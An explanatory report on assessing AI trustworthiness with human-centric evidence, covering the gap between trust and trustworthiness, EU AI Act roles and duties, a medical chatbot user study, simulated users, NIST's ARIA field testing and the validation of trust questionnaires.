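# Human-centric evaluation and continuous stakeholder feedback in assessing the trustworthiness of AI

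## What a trustworthiness assessment is, and what makes one human-centric

A trustworthiness assessment is a documented judgement, with supporting evidence, of how far people should rely on an AI system for a stated use. Developers write these assessments to win customers or satisfy regulators, buyers write them to choose between products, and public bodies write them to defend a choice afterwards. Some of the evidence comes from the system itself, including its training data, code and answers to test cases. The rest has to come from the staff who work with the system and the members of the public whose cases it handles. An evaluation is human-centric when its evidence includes how people use, experience or are affected by the system, and not only how the model performs alone.

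A tool that screens applications for sickness benefit might check each one for irregularities and signs of fraud, then flag the doubtful ones for a case handler at the benefits agency to investigate. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, such tools are high-risk under the EU's AI Act. They remain high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, because a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay or suspension. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk tools to December 2027 at the earliest.

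### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system has the properties that would justify relying on it for a stated use. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, which can be present when those properties are missing and absent when the system has them.

People can trust an AI system that isn't trustworthy. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, cite a 2023 study by J. Tan and colleagues, who tried ChatGPT on simulated legal cases and found that lay people often over-trust it. The finding describes a 2023 product, and the models behind ChatGPT have improved greatly since then, but the same mismatch can arise with any system whose answers sound more reliable than they are. People can also distrust a trustworthy system. Suppose the benefits agency replaces a bad screening tool with one that is trustworthy for its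 use. The new flags are right far more often, but the case handlers remember the old ones, so they don't trust the tool and close the flagged files unread.

*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), which draws on interviews with practitioners, treats trust as the user's own estimate of a system's trustworthiness, which may be far from accurate. It reports that attaching ethical credentials to AI products can raise people's trust. Because a credential doesn't change the product itself, trust can rise without any improvement in trustworthiness. Vendors have little reason to correct excess trust because, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, a company that advertised its product's weaknesses would lose sales. An assessor who asks only whether people trust a system may therefore measure the effect of its marketing rather than its trustworthiness.

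Official definitions have not always separated these things. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) quotes the definition of trust that the EU's expert group on AI adopted in 2019. It covers beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or the willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or some combination of the two. Under that definition, a survey item about whether the tool seems competent and one about whether the respondent would act on its flags both count as measures of trust, though the answers could easily differ. The paper criticizes the discussion for including almost nothing about what the people who must do the trusting understand by the word.

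### The people around a system

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, operates, uses, oversees or is affected by an AI system. In the sickness-benefit example, a software company is the developer, the agency is the deployer because it runs the tool under its own authority, and the case handlers are the users. The applicants are affected persons because the tool helps make decisions about them, even if they never see it or know it exists.

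The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses slightly different terms. Its nearest term to developer is "provider", which covers a body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An agency that built its tool in-house would be both provider and deployer. Article 3 has 68 definitions, but none for "user" or "affected person". The definitions cover the case handler only as part of the agency, and they mention people in the applicant's position only in the entry on AI literacy.

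These people hold different evidence. The developer knows how the tool performed on test data, and the agency knows how many staff it can spare to check flags. A case handler can tell which flags make no sense. An applicant can report that the record behind a flag is out of date, or describe how six weeks without payment affected the household.

### What a test of the model can measure

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, presented guidelines that define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises their seven core requirements. These are not binding, and the group later used them as the basis for a self-assessment checklist called ALTAI. The right-hand column is this report's attempt to sort the requirements by how one might test them, which the guidelines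 do not do.

| Requirement | Content | Measurable on the model alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People make informed decisions and keep proper control of the system | No; it depends on the people in control |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, with a fallback plan | Largely, apart from whether the fallback plan works |
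| Privacy and data governance | Personal data stay protected, sound and open only to those with a right to them | Partly: data quality and leaks, but not who has access in the office |
| Transparency | People know they are dealing with AI, can trace its decisions and get explanations that suit them | Partly: traceability, but not whether an explanation makes sense to its reader |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all, and stakeholders take part throughout its life | Partly: differences between groups, but not which differences are unfair |
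| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits people, including future generations, and is sustainable | Mostly not, apart from figures such as energy use |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and redress is available | No; it depends on institutions |

Research on evaluation methods has concentrated on what existing metrics can measure. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *Ethical AI Governance*, screened nearly 400 papers for ways of evaluating trustworthy AI and kept 34. The most common methods were conceptual schemes, which lacked either the detail needed to apply them or any test of whether they work. Fully automatic scoring existed mainly for fairness, with a few methods for technical aspects of safety, because it needs a predefined metric and many parts of trustworthiness have none. Even for fairness, they conclude,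 a person has to decide what is fair in the given use. Newer tools have appeared since 2024, but they do not remove the need for that judgment.

### Technical audits and human-centric evaluation

A technical audit examines a system's data, code or outputs against set metrics, without evidence from users or affected people. The word "audit" alone is broader. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) counts qualitative analysis of users' experiences as an audit method, along with code review and the study of input-output pairs. An auditor may examine the model, the product around it or the way an organisation governs it. Audits of any kind can miss effects that become visible only over a long period.

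A hypothetical example shows what a technical audit leaves open. Suppose the auditor runs the screening tool on 10,000 past applications, of which 200 were fraudulent. The tool flags 180 of the fraudulent applications (90 per cent) and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones (5 per cent). The case handlers therefore receive 670 flags, of which about 27 per cent are correct. These figures are useful, and the auditor can calculate them without consulting anyone.

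What happens to the 490 honest applicants depends on the case handlers. If they check every flag within a day and clear the honest applicants, the tool does those applicants little harm. If they assume the tool is right and refuse half of these claims, 245 people lose money they were entitled to. If they ignore the flags altogether, they catch no fraud through the tool, despite its 90 per cent detection rate. The model and its scores are identical in each case, but the tool's stated use was to help case handlers find fraud without harming honest claimants, and its fitness for that use depends on what they do with the flags. A human-centric evaluation would therefore include observing the case handlers at work and asking applicants what happened to them.

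"Human-centric" has at least three senses in this field, and an assessment can satisfy one without satisfying the others. Often it means testing with users. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) sets out a scheme that rates a system from level 1 to 4 on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. The scheme considers the human and the AI as a team only at level 4, which the paper describes as perhaps aspirational for most systems. That seems too late for the screening tool, because the team accounts for the entire difference between no refusals and 245.

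Other writing uses "human-centric" to mean consulting affected people. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, defines public participation as measures, including decision-making power, that let the people most likely to be affected by a system influence its design and deployment. Having case handlers try out a new screen for an afternoon would not meet this definition.

A lawyer may be thinking of the competence of the staff who run the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The agency could meet that duty by training its case handlers and letting them overrule the tool, without asking applicants anything.

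Who is consulted affects what an assessor checks. Ruston McAleer and Borotis describe THEMIS 5.0, an EU-funded project that involved professionals in working out what a trustworthiness assessment should cover. Clinicians stressed high overall accuracy, journalists pointed out that accuracy varies between languages, and port operators wanted models that stay stable when conditions change. In response, the project is adding tools that assess accuracy for individual cases, alongside the group and overall figures. These professionals would all use such systems at work, and a patient might have asked for something else.

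The statement that a company "involved stakeholders" also doesn't show much on its own. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) observes that such involvement is already common in commercial software development, but potentially with a different focus from the one in guidance on responsible AI. A developer that interviews the benefits agency about the features it would pay for has involved a stakeholder but learned nothing about the applicants.

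### How researchers define and measure trustworthiness

Researchers also have trouble with these distinctions. Mehrotra and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied, of two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). They searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings for the word "trustworthiness", screened 235 papers and kept 43.

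The reviewers found no common definition. Their seven themes include transparency, compliance with benchmarks and audits, ethical considerations, and justified reliance on a system that works. Transparency and justified reliance are in tension, since a system might earn reliance by being open to inspection or by having a record of good results, regardless of how it works internally. The reviewers also matched the papers to the dimensions in an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each. Safety and reliability came up in only three each, which is odd because trustworthiness is supposed to be about what people can rely on.

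The measures were just as mixed. Some researchers gave people questionnaires with rating scales, or counted how often participants agreed with the system's answer. Others computed precision, the share of a system's flags that are right, and recall, the share of true cases it finds. Questionnaires and agreement counts measure people's trust, while precision and recall measure properties of the system. The reviewers' main objection is that the field conflates the two. They also looked for verification, meaning objective evidence that a system has the quality in question, and validation, meaning objective evidence that it has that quality under real conditions of use. They found no explicit attempt at either in 34 of the 43 papers, and the other nine worked in controlled settings.

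These numbers cover only academic papers at two venues, so they are little evidence of what companies or regulators do. A search for one word also misses audits that don't use it. Sorting papers into themes takes judgement too. When three coders sorted a quarter of the papers, their agreement score (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.62 at first and rose to 0.91 after about two months of discussion. The conflation of trust with trustworthiness is a more reliable finding than any of the counts, because a reader can see it directly in the list of measures.

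### The assessment cycle

An assessor starts by defining the system's use and its limits, because small differences in use can change whether it counts as high-risk. In the European Commission's examples, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an applicant's eligibility is high-risk, but one that tells the case handler the applicant's age is not, because it performs a narrow procedural task. For the screening tool, the document might state that the tool flags sickness-benefit applications for a case handler to investigate, that nobody may refuse a claim based on a flag alone, and that the agency may not use the tool on housing applications.

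The assessor then gathers evidence, from the model and from people, and judges whether it supports relying on the tool for that use. The assessor can't make this judgement by formula because, as Mehrotra and colleagues put it, there is no ground truth about how much trustworthiness a given performance or explainability score amounts to. They want developers to justify the measures they pick and how they combine them. Deciding whether to launch the tool is a later step, often taken by somebody else. An assessor might find the tool trustworthy for new applications but not for renewals, and the agency would still have to choose between a partial launch, a delay and no launch.

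Post-market monitoring begins once the tool is in use. The provider systematically collects and reviews evidence from that use. The purpose of this monitoring under the AI Act is to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. The agency and its staff will see much of the evidence before the provider does, so they have to pass it on.

A reassessment trigger is an event or threshold, fixed in advance, that obliges the assessor to reopen the assessment. For example, case handlers might overturn more than a set share of flags in a month, or parliament might change the rules on sickness benefit. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* reports from its interviews a practice of "done-once-and-forget" risk assessment at a single step of development, which is not enough for systems that go on learning. The AI Act's rule on risk management, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires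 a continuous process with regular review and updating throughout the life of a high-risk system. A revised verdict may narrow or widen the stated use, and the assessor then has to gather evidence for the new use.

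## Testing an AI system with the people who use it

An assessor can learn how people use a system by giving them the system and a task, then recording what they do. The study can be as informal as an afternoon watching case handlers at work, or as strict as a medical trial. A strict study takes more planning, but it can show whether people do better with the system than without it.

### The parts of a user study

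In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues. It reports a strict test of whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms at home.

Participants in a user study should resemble the people who will use the system. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched each group to national demographics. Doctors would have been unsuitable because they already know which symptoms matter.

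The tasks should resemble real use. The researchers wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. In one, the participant played a 20-year-old student who got a sudden, severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, since real patients have to work out for themselves what matters. Participants then chose the health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

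Researchers also have to settle the right answers before scoring begins. Three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list. For some systems, the right answers are harder to establish. Investigators may need months to find out whether a sickness-benefit claim was honest, so a study of the screening tool would have to use old cases with known outcomes.

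A control group does the same tasks without the system. In this study, its members could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers needed this comparison to tell whether the chatbot helped or the tasks were just easy.

The other three groups used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, one model per group. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random. If participants had chosen their own group, the chatbot users might have been younger or more comfortable with technology than the rest, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of the chatbot with the effects of those differences. Each group gave 600 responses, with at most two from each person. The researchers registered their design and analysis plan for the human study in advance,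 which kept them from picking the most striking comparison afterwards.

### Where the right answers went missing

The models did better alone than when participants used them. Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right service in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

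To trace the loss, Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer named one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

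Some of the loss occurred because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only some of the relevant details, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

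The models made mistakes of their own. One recommended calling part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and it advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important clue for a doctor, but a patient may not know to mention it.

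Participants also left out some of the answers the models gave them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

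Averaged over the three models, out of every 100 cases, the models could name a relevant condition in about 95 and did name one in conversation in about 69, but participants included one in their final answer in fewer than 35. The larger drop came after the model had already named a relevant condition, so more medical knowledge would have done little to prevent it. A model that asked better questions might have reduced the first drop, and one that ranked its suggestions clearly might have reduced the second.

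The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and the participants. It gave credit for any match and took nothing off for wrong guesses, so a model that lists many conditions has more chances to score than a participant who lists one. This doesn't explain why the chatbot users did no better than the control group, because people wrote the final answers in both groups. The participants were also acting out symptoms, and Bean and colleagues point out that the study leaves aside the urgency and stress of real illness, which could make people more or less careful.

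### Exam questions and simulated users as substitutes

User studies are slow, and preparing them takes the right expertise. Participant fees can be a small part of the cost. The 1,298 people in this study received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Seven doctors wrote and checked the scenarios. A developer would prefer an automated test that runs overnight, and Bean and colleagues checked whether either of two such tests would have predicted their results.

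They began with 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They compared each model's exam score on a topic with the results of the people who had used that model. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so an assessor couldn't have used them to predict which scenarios would go badly.

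The researchers then replaced the participants with a simulated user, a copy of GPT-4o instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. They gave it a scenario and had it consult one of the three models in ordinary language. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases and chose the right service in 57.3 per cent, both well above the real participants' rates.

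The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did, whereas real participants given the same scenario disagreed with one another. For the choice of service, a score ten points higher among simulated patients corresponded to a score only two to three points higher among real participants, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. A likely reason is that the simulated patient could see the whole scenario and restate it in order, while people skim and forget. The experiment used only one model from 2024 as the patient, with one set of instructions. A better simulator may come closer, but its developer would still need results from real people to show that it does.

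### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and collected their data between August and October of that year, 16 months before publication. Today's models are far more capable. The researchers accept that their results are only a lower bound on what LLMs can do, but they say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between a model's score alone and its score with people. Their figures are consistent with both possibilities. The models already named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, which left little room to improve on knowledge but plenty on asking questions and explaining, and newer models may well be better at both. Repeating the experiment with a current model would show which possibility holds for that model. Two papers from 2026 test newer models on medical conversations, but neither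 had human participants.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, studied the opening message, where Bean's participants first ran into trouble. In July 2026 they sent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vague, misspelled complaints such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", then revealed the alarming facts over later messages. They tested four cases on each of three models, for a total of 12 conversations. In eight, the first reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency. But in nine, the first reply also gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything, and a patient who felt reassured might have stopped reading there.

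Adding an instruction to ask first reduced those nine to zero, but the models still did not reliably ask the right question. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, but with the instruction only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues also ran two of the cases with a simulated patient that answered only what the model asked. This is a sensible use of simulation because it tests whether the model asks for a fact and doesn't try to predict how a person would fare. The study is small, with one run per combination and no statistical tests, so it can show that current models sometimes advise too early but not how often.

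In January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers, on cases written by clinicians. They reported that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) objects that the test resembled an exam. The prompts told the system to choose one of four letters, to rely only on the information in the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

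They wrote 17 scenarios and gave them to five newer models, once with the exam-style instructions and once as plain messages like those a patient might type. Accuracy rose from 63.6 to 70.1 per cent with the plain messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.7 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.6. Requiring models to choose one of four letters had a much larger effect on a single asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 picked the right letter in 4 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, and two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

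This is good evidence that a test's format can create failures that wouldn't occur in conversation. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. When they tried the original study's prompts on the two headline emergencies, removing the exam instructions helped some models and hurt others. The two LLMs that judged the free-text answers were also among the five models tested. Even with plain messages, about 30 per cent of the recommendations were wrong.

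Both sides in this dispute also relied on imagined patients. Two researchers wrote the "natural" messages, and no conversation followed any of them. Only a study with real patients can show whether they would include the facts in these messages, and Bean's transcripts give some reason to doubt that they would.

### The lag between models and evidence

Old models are a general problem in medical research on LLMs. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analysed 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed, covering January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5 per cent used a design that was randomised, controlled or prospective (following events forward from the study's start), and just 84 were randomised controlled trials. The 11,628 records include reviews and commentaries, so the share of these designs among actual experiments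 is higher, though probably still small.

Among studies that named a model, the average time between the release of the newest model named and the study's publication grew from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to eighteen. Some growth was inevitable, because a model that its developer has abandoned gets a quarter older every quarter. Researchers moved to newer models, but only fast enough to offset 56 per cent of that ageing.

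Bin Tareaf and colleagues traced the lag in randomised trials to the use of discontinued model families rather than to the slow pace of trials. Sixty-two per cent of the trials evaluated a family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16 per cent of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among studies of families still under development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs. That comparison rests on 22 trials, so it can't rule out a moderate delay from the trials themselves. The researchers could also calculate a lag for only about half of the records, because they took model names from titles and abstracts alone.

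They suggest treating the model as a replaceable part of the trial. An assessor could then keep the tasks, the agreed answers and the control condition, and recruit new participants each time the developer changes the model. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and data, so other researchers can already reuse them in this way. However, later models may have seen the published scenarios in training, which would inflate their scores when tested alone.

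### Field testing in NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine tests of the model with tests on people in one evaluation programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) explains that benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model, assess only the system's output and so miss what people do with it.

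ARIA has three levels of testing. In model testing, an evaluator sends the system a fixed script to confirm that it can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it misbehave. In field testing, researchers observe ordinary people using it for realistic tasks. *Reality Check* (2025) describes field testing as taking place under semi-controlled conditions over multiple sessions, which gives researchers a chance to see people adapt to a system and to find rare situations that one-message tests miss.

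*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which NIST tested seven applications from five organisations in three scenarios. The scenarios involved discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's dietary needs, and planning travel. These tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious problems. A system that reveals the end of a series might also leak private information, and one that invents a bus route might invent other facts.

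The materials that NIST (2025) published in November show how a script differs from a field test. The meal-planning script consisted of eight messages about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. These included requests for versions suitable for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease, and a request for the food as raw as possible. Field testers planned meals they might want to eat and sent as many messages as they liked. They then filled in a questionnaire on whether the information was helpful and complete, and how likely they were to cook the meal. Across the pilot, seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues for problems such as outdated information.

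NIST gives example scores for three applications, each in a different scenario. The scores run from 0 to 10, with higher meaning more risk. They are based on the annotators' labels and, where there were human testers, the testers' own ratings.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
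| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Field testing showed more risk than scripted testing did for the travel planner and the television guide. The comparison is clearest for outdated information, because annotators answered the same question about both kinds of conversation. The travel planner scored 0.0 on the script and 2.81 in the field, the television guide 2.17 and 4.11, and the meal planner 4.24 and 5.12. Scripted testing can only reveal outdated answers to questions the script's author thought of. The television script, for example, had three questions, all about *Friends*, a series that ended in 2004.

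The field testers also found that the television guide wasn't much use. Annotators had seen no problem with the quality of its scripted answers, but testers' ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction were each 5.00. If NIST converted the seven-point questionnaire scale evenly, that is the middle of the scale, so the testers were lukewarm. They gave the guide the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, but annotators recorded some rule violations in the same conversations, with a score of 3.26. NIST counted withholding permitted information as a violation, as well as revealing a spoiler. All of these scores would fit a guide that avoided spoilers by saying too little, but they would also fit one that revealed spoilers the testers didn't recognise because they hadn't seen the series.

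The meal planner did worse in the scripted test than with users. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations. The users may have missed problems that the annotators caught, the model may cope badly with automated messages, or the script may not have resembled the way people plan meals. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to someone with a nut allergy. If users missed problems, the application is more dangerous than they think, but if the script was unrealistic, the high risk score is weak evidence about ordinary use.

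NIST's more detailed scores suggest that the first explanation is at most partly right. Annotators who read the conversations also saw less risk in the field ones, scoring them 3.56 against 6.30 for the scripted ones. On basic functionality, the scores were 1.88 and 9.00. The field conversations themselves seem to have gone better, regardless of what the users noticed.

All of these numbers come from small samples. Greenberg and colleagues drew on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions, and they warn that the meal planner's high scripted scores rest on few observations. They had no measure of uncertainty, so they declined to rank the models. Some of the scores look uninformative. When annotators rated the field conversations for superfluous information, one application scored 7.41 and the other two scored 7.42, which is hard to believe for three systems doing different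 tasks.

The pilot also had no control group, so it can't show whether people plan better meals with the application than with a cookbook. Its questionnaire recorded whether testers thought they would cook the meal, not whether they did or whether it was safe for them to eat. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

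## Measuring users' trust and whether it is warranted

A trust score can't show whether a system deserves its users' trust. Suppose the benefits agency surveys its case handlers, and they rate their trust in the screening tool at an average of 4.2 out of 5. The score may be high because the tool's flags are usually right, or because nobody tells the handlers how flagged cases turn out. An assessor has to find out what the handlers based their trust on and what they do when a flag is wrong.

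### How people judge a system from cues

People can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, such as an accuracy figure in a manual, a company's logo or a plainly wrong answer. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues built this idea into the Trustworthiness Assessment Model in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025). They adapted the model from psychologists' accounts of how people judge one another, for instance by taking talkativeness and colourful clothes as signs of an outgoing personality. "Assessment" here means a judgement that someone forms in their mind and may never write down.

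A person's judgement is accurate if the trustworthiness they perceive matches the system's actual trustworthiness. In the model, this depends on four conditions, and a failure in any one of them can make the judgement inaccurate.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail with the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue is a good sign of whether the system is trustworthy | Handlers go by the polished interface, which would look the same if the flags were random |
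| Availability | People have access to the cue | The vendor doesn't release its error rates |
| Detection | People notice the cue | The error rates are in a document behind a faint link |
| Utilisation | People interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight | A handler who saw one bad flag on the first morning dismisses a test on 10,000 applications |

Earlier studies cited by Schlicker and colleagues suggest that poor utilisation is common. Lay people gave more weight to a few of their own experiences than to large-scale tests, and errors damaged trust more when they came early.

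A person can also use every available cue well and still be wrong. If the tool fails on a new type of medical certificate and the screen shows no sign of the problem, a handler who accepts the flag has made a justified but inaccurate judgement. Retraining the handler wouldn't help. The agency would have to supply the missing cue, perhaps a notice that the tool has never processed this type of certificate.

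In the model, trustworthiness also depends on the standards and circumstances of the person judging. In one of its examples, two people want a system to classify skin cancers with at least 90 per cent accuracy. If it achieves 95 per cent on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin, it meets that standard for the light-skinned person but not for the dark-skinned person. An assessor can't write a separate verdict for everyone, but can state which standard they applied and for whom the system meets it.

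One person's judgement then becomes a cue for others. A developer tests a system and publishes some of the results, a certifier uses them to award a label, a manager buys the labelled product, and a new employee sees colleagues using it happily. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. They save people from repeating the tests, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them, and information can be lost at each step.

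The screening tool's figures show how this can happen. In the test on 10,000 past applications, 200 of which were fraudulent, it correctly flagged 180 and correctly passed 9,310, so its developer could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. A tool that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate. If case handlers get this figure of 95 per cent from a brochure and a manager's speech, they may assume that 95 per cent of the flags are right, when only 27 per cent are.

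Schlicker and colleagues did not test their model experimentally, but its emphasis on other people has some support. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven who had been subject to an AI-assisted decision, mostly as job applicants. Trust in a system depended more on the other people involved than on the system's features. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited some participants from among colleagues and friends. Still, an assessor could easily ask users where they got their opinion of a system.

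### Building and validating a trust questionnaire

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. They ask people how strongly they agree with each of a set of statements, called items, and average the answers. The Trust Scale for the AI Context, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2023, has eight items with answers from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). One item is "The outputs of the AI are very predictable". Another is "I am wary of the AI", and researchers reverse its score before averaging.

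Validating a trust questionnaire means checking that people's answers vary as answers about trust should. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,485 US residents. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly, and filled in questionnaires after each. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The bad car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

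The researchers checked internal consistency, meaning whether people who score high on one item also score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect consistency. Alpha was 0.95, as was a related coefficient, omega. For eight items, an alpha of 0.95 means an average correlation of roughly 0.7 between any two of them. The researchers also used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate things a set of items measures. The answers mostly fitted a single factor, so it is reasonable to combine them into one score.

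The scale that researchers use most, a 12-item one from 2000 by Jian and colleagues, did less well. The answers fitted two factors better than the single dimension its developers had assumed, with trust at one end and distrust at the other. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. On a scale of 1 to 7, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, and the bad one averaged 2.00 and 4.81. A single score can fall in the middle for different reasons. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have little trust and little distrust, while someone who relies on one for poems but double-checks its scientific references may have plenty of both.

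None of these checks establishes that respondents are right about the system. Handlers misled by a salesman could produce an alpha of 0.95, because alpha measures only how consistent their answers are with one another. The video experiment shows that trust scores fall when a system visibly fails. It gives less reason to think they fall when the errors are plausible, and a wrongly flagged benefit claim can look just like a correctly flagged one.

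Validation studies also tend not to measure real behaviour. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two experiments on the older scale, with 270 participants each. Statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems. But the participants had only read a short description of a system, and they reported their intentions by answering more questions. The paper also offers a three-item version of the scale, useful for measuring trust repeatedly without interrupting people's work.

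### What people say and what they do

Stated trust and behaviour often go together, but an assessor can't substitute one for the other. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' ratings of their advisers mostly tracked how much they relied on them. But participants gave one deliberately unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed its advice in 61 per cent of the final trials, even after receiving feedback. The ratings were generally more sensitive to the quality of the advice than the behaviour was. Questionnaires are therefore worth keeping, because they can reveal doubts that people don't act on.

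Convenience may explain part of the gap between trust and reliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it more because they faced social barriers to approaching a person. Time pressure could have a similar effect on case handlers. High stakes, by contrast, can stop people from following a system they trust.

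Some researchers define trust by behaviour. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reduced checking, so the less often users verify a chatbot's answers, the more they trust it. An assessor can measure this from a log of what users open and look up, without asking for their opinions.

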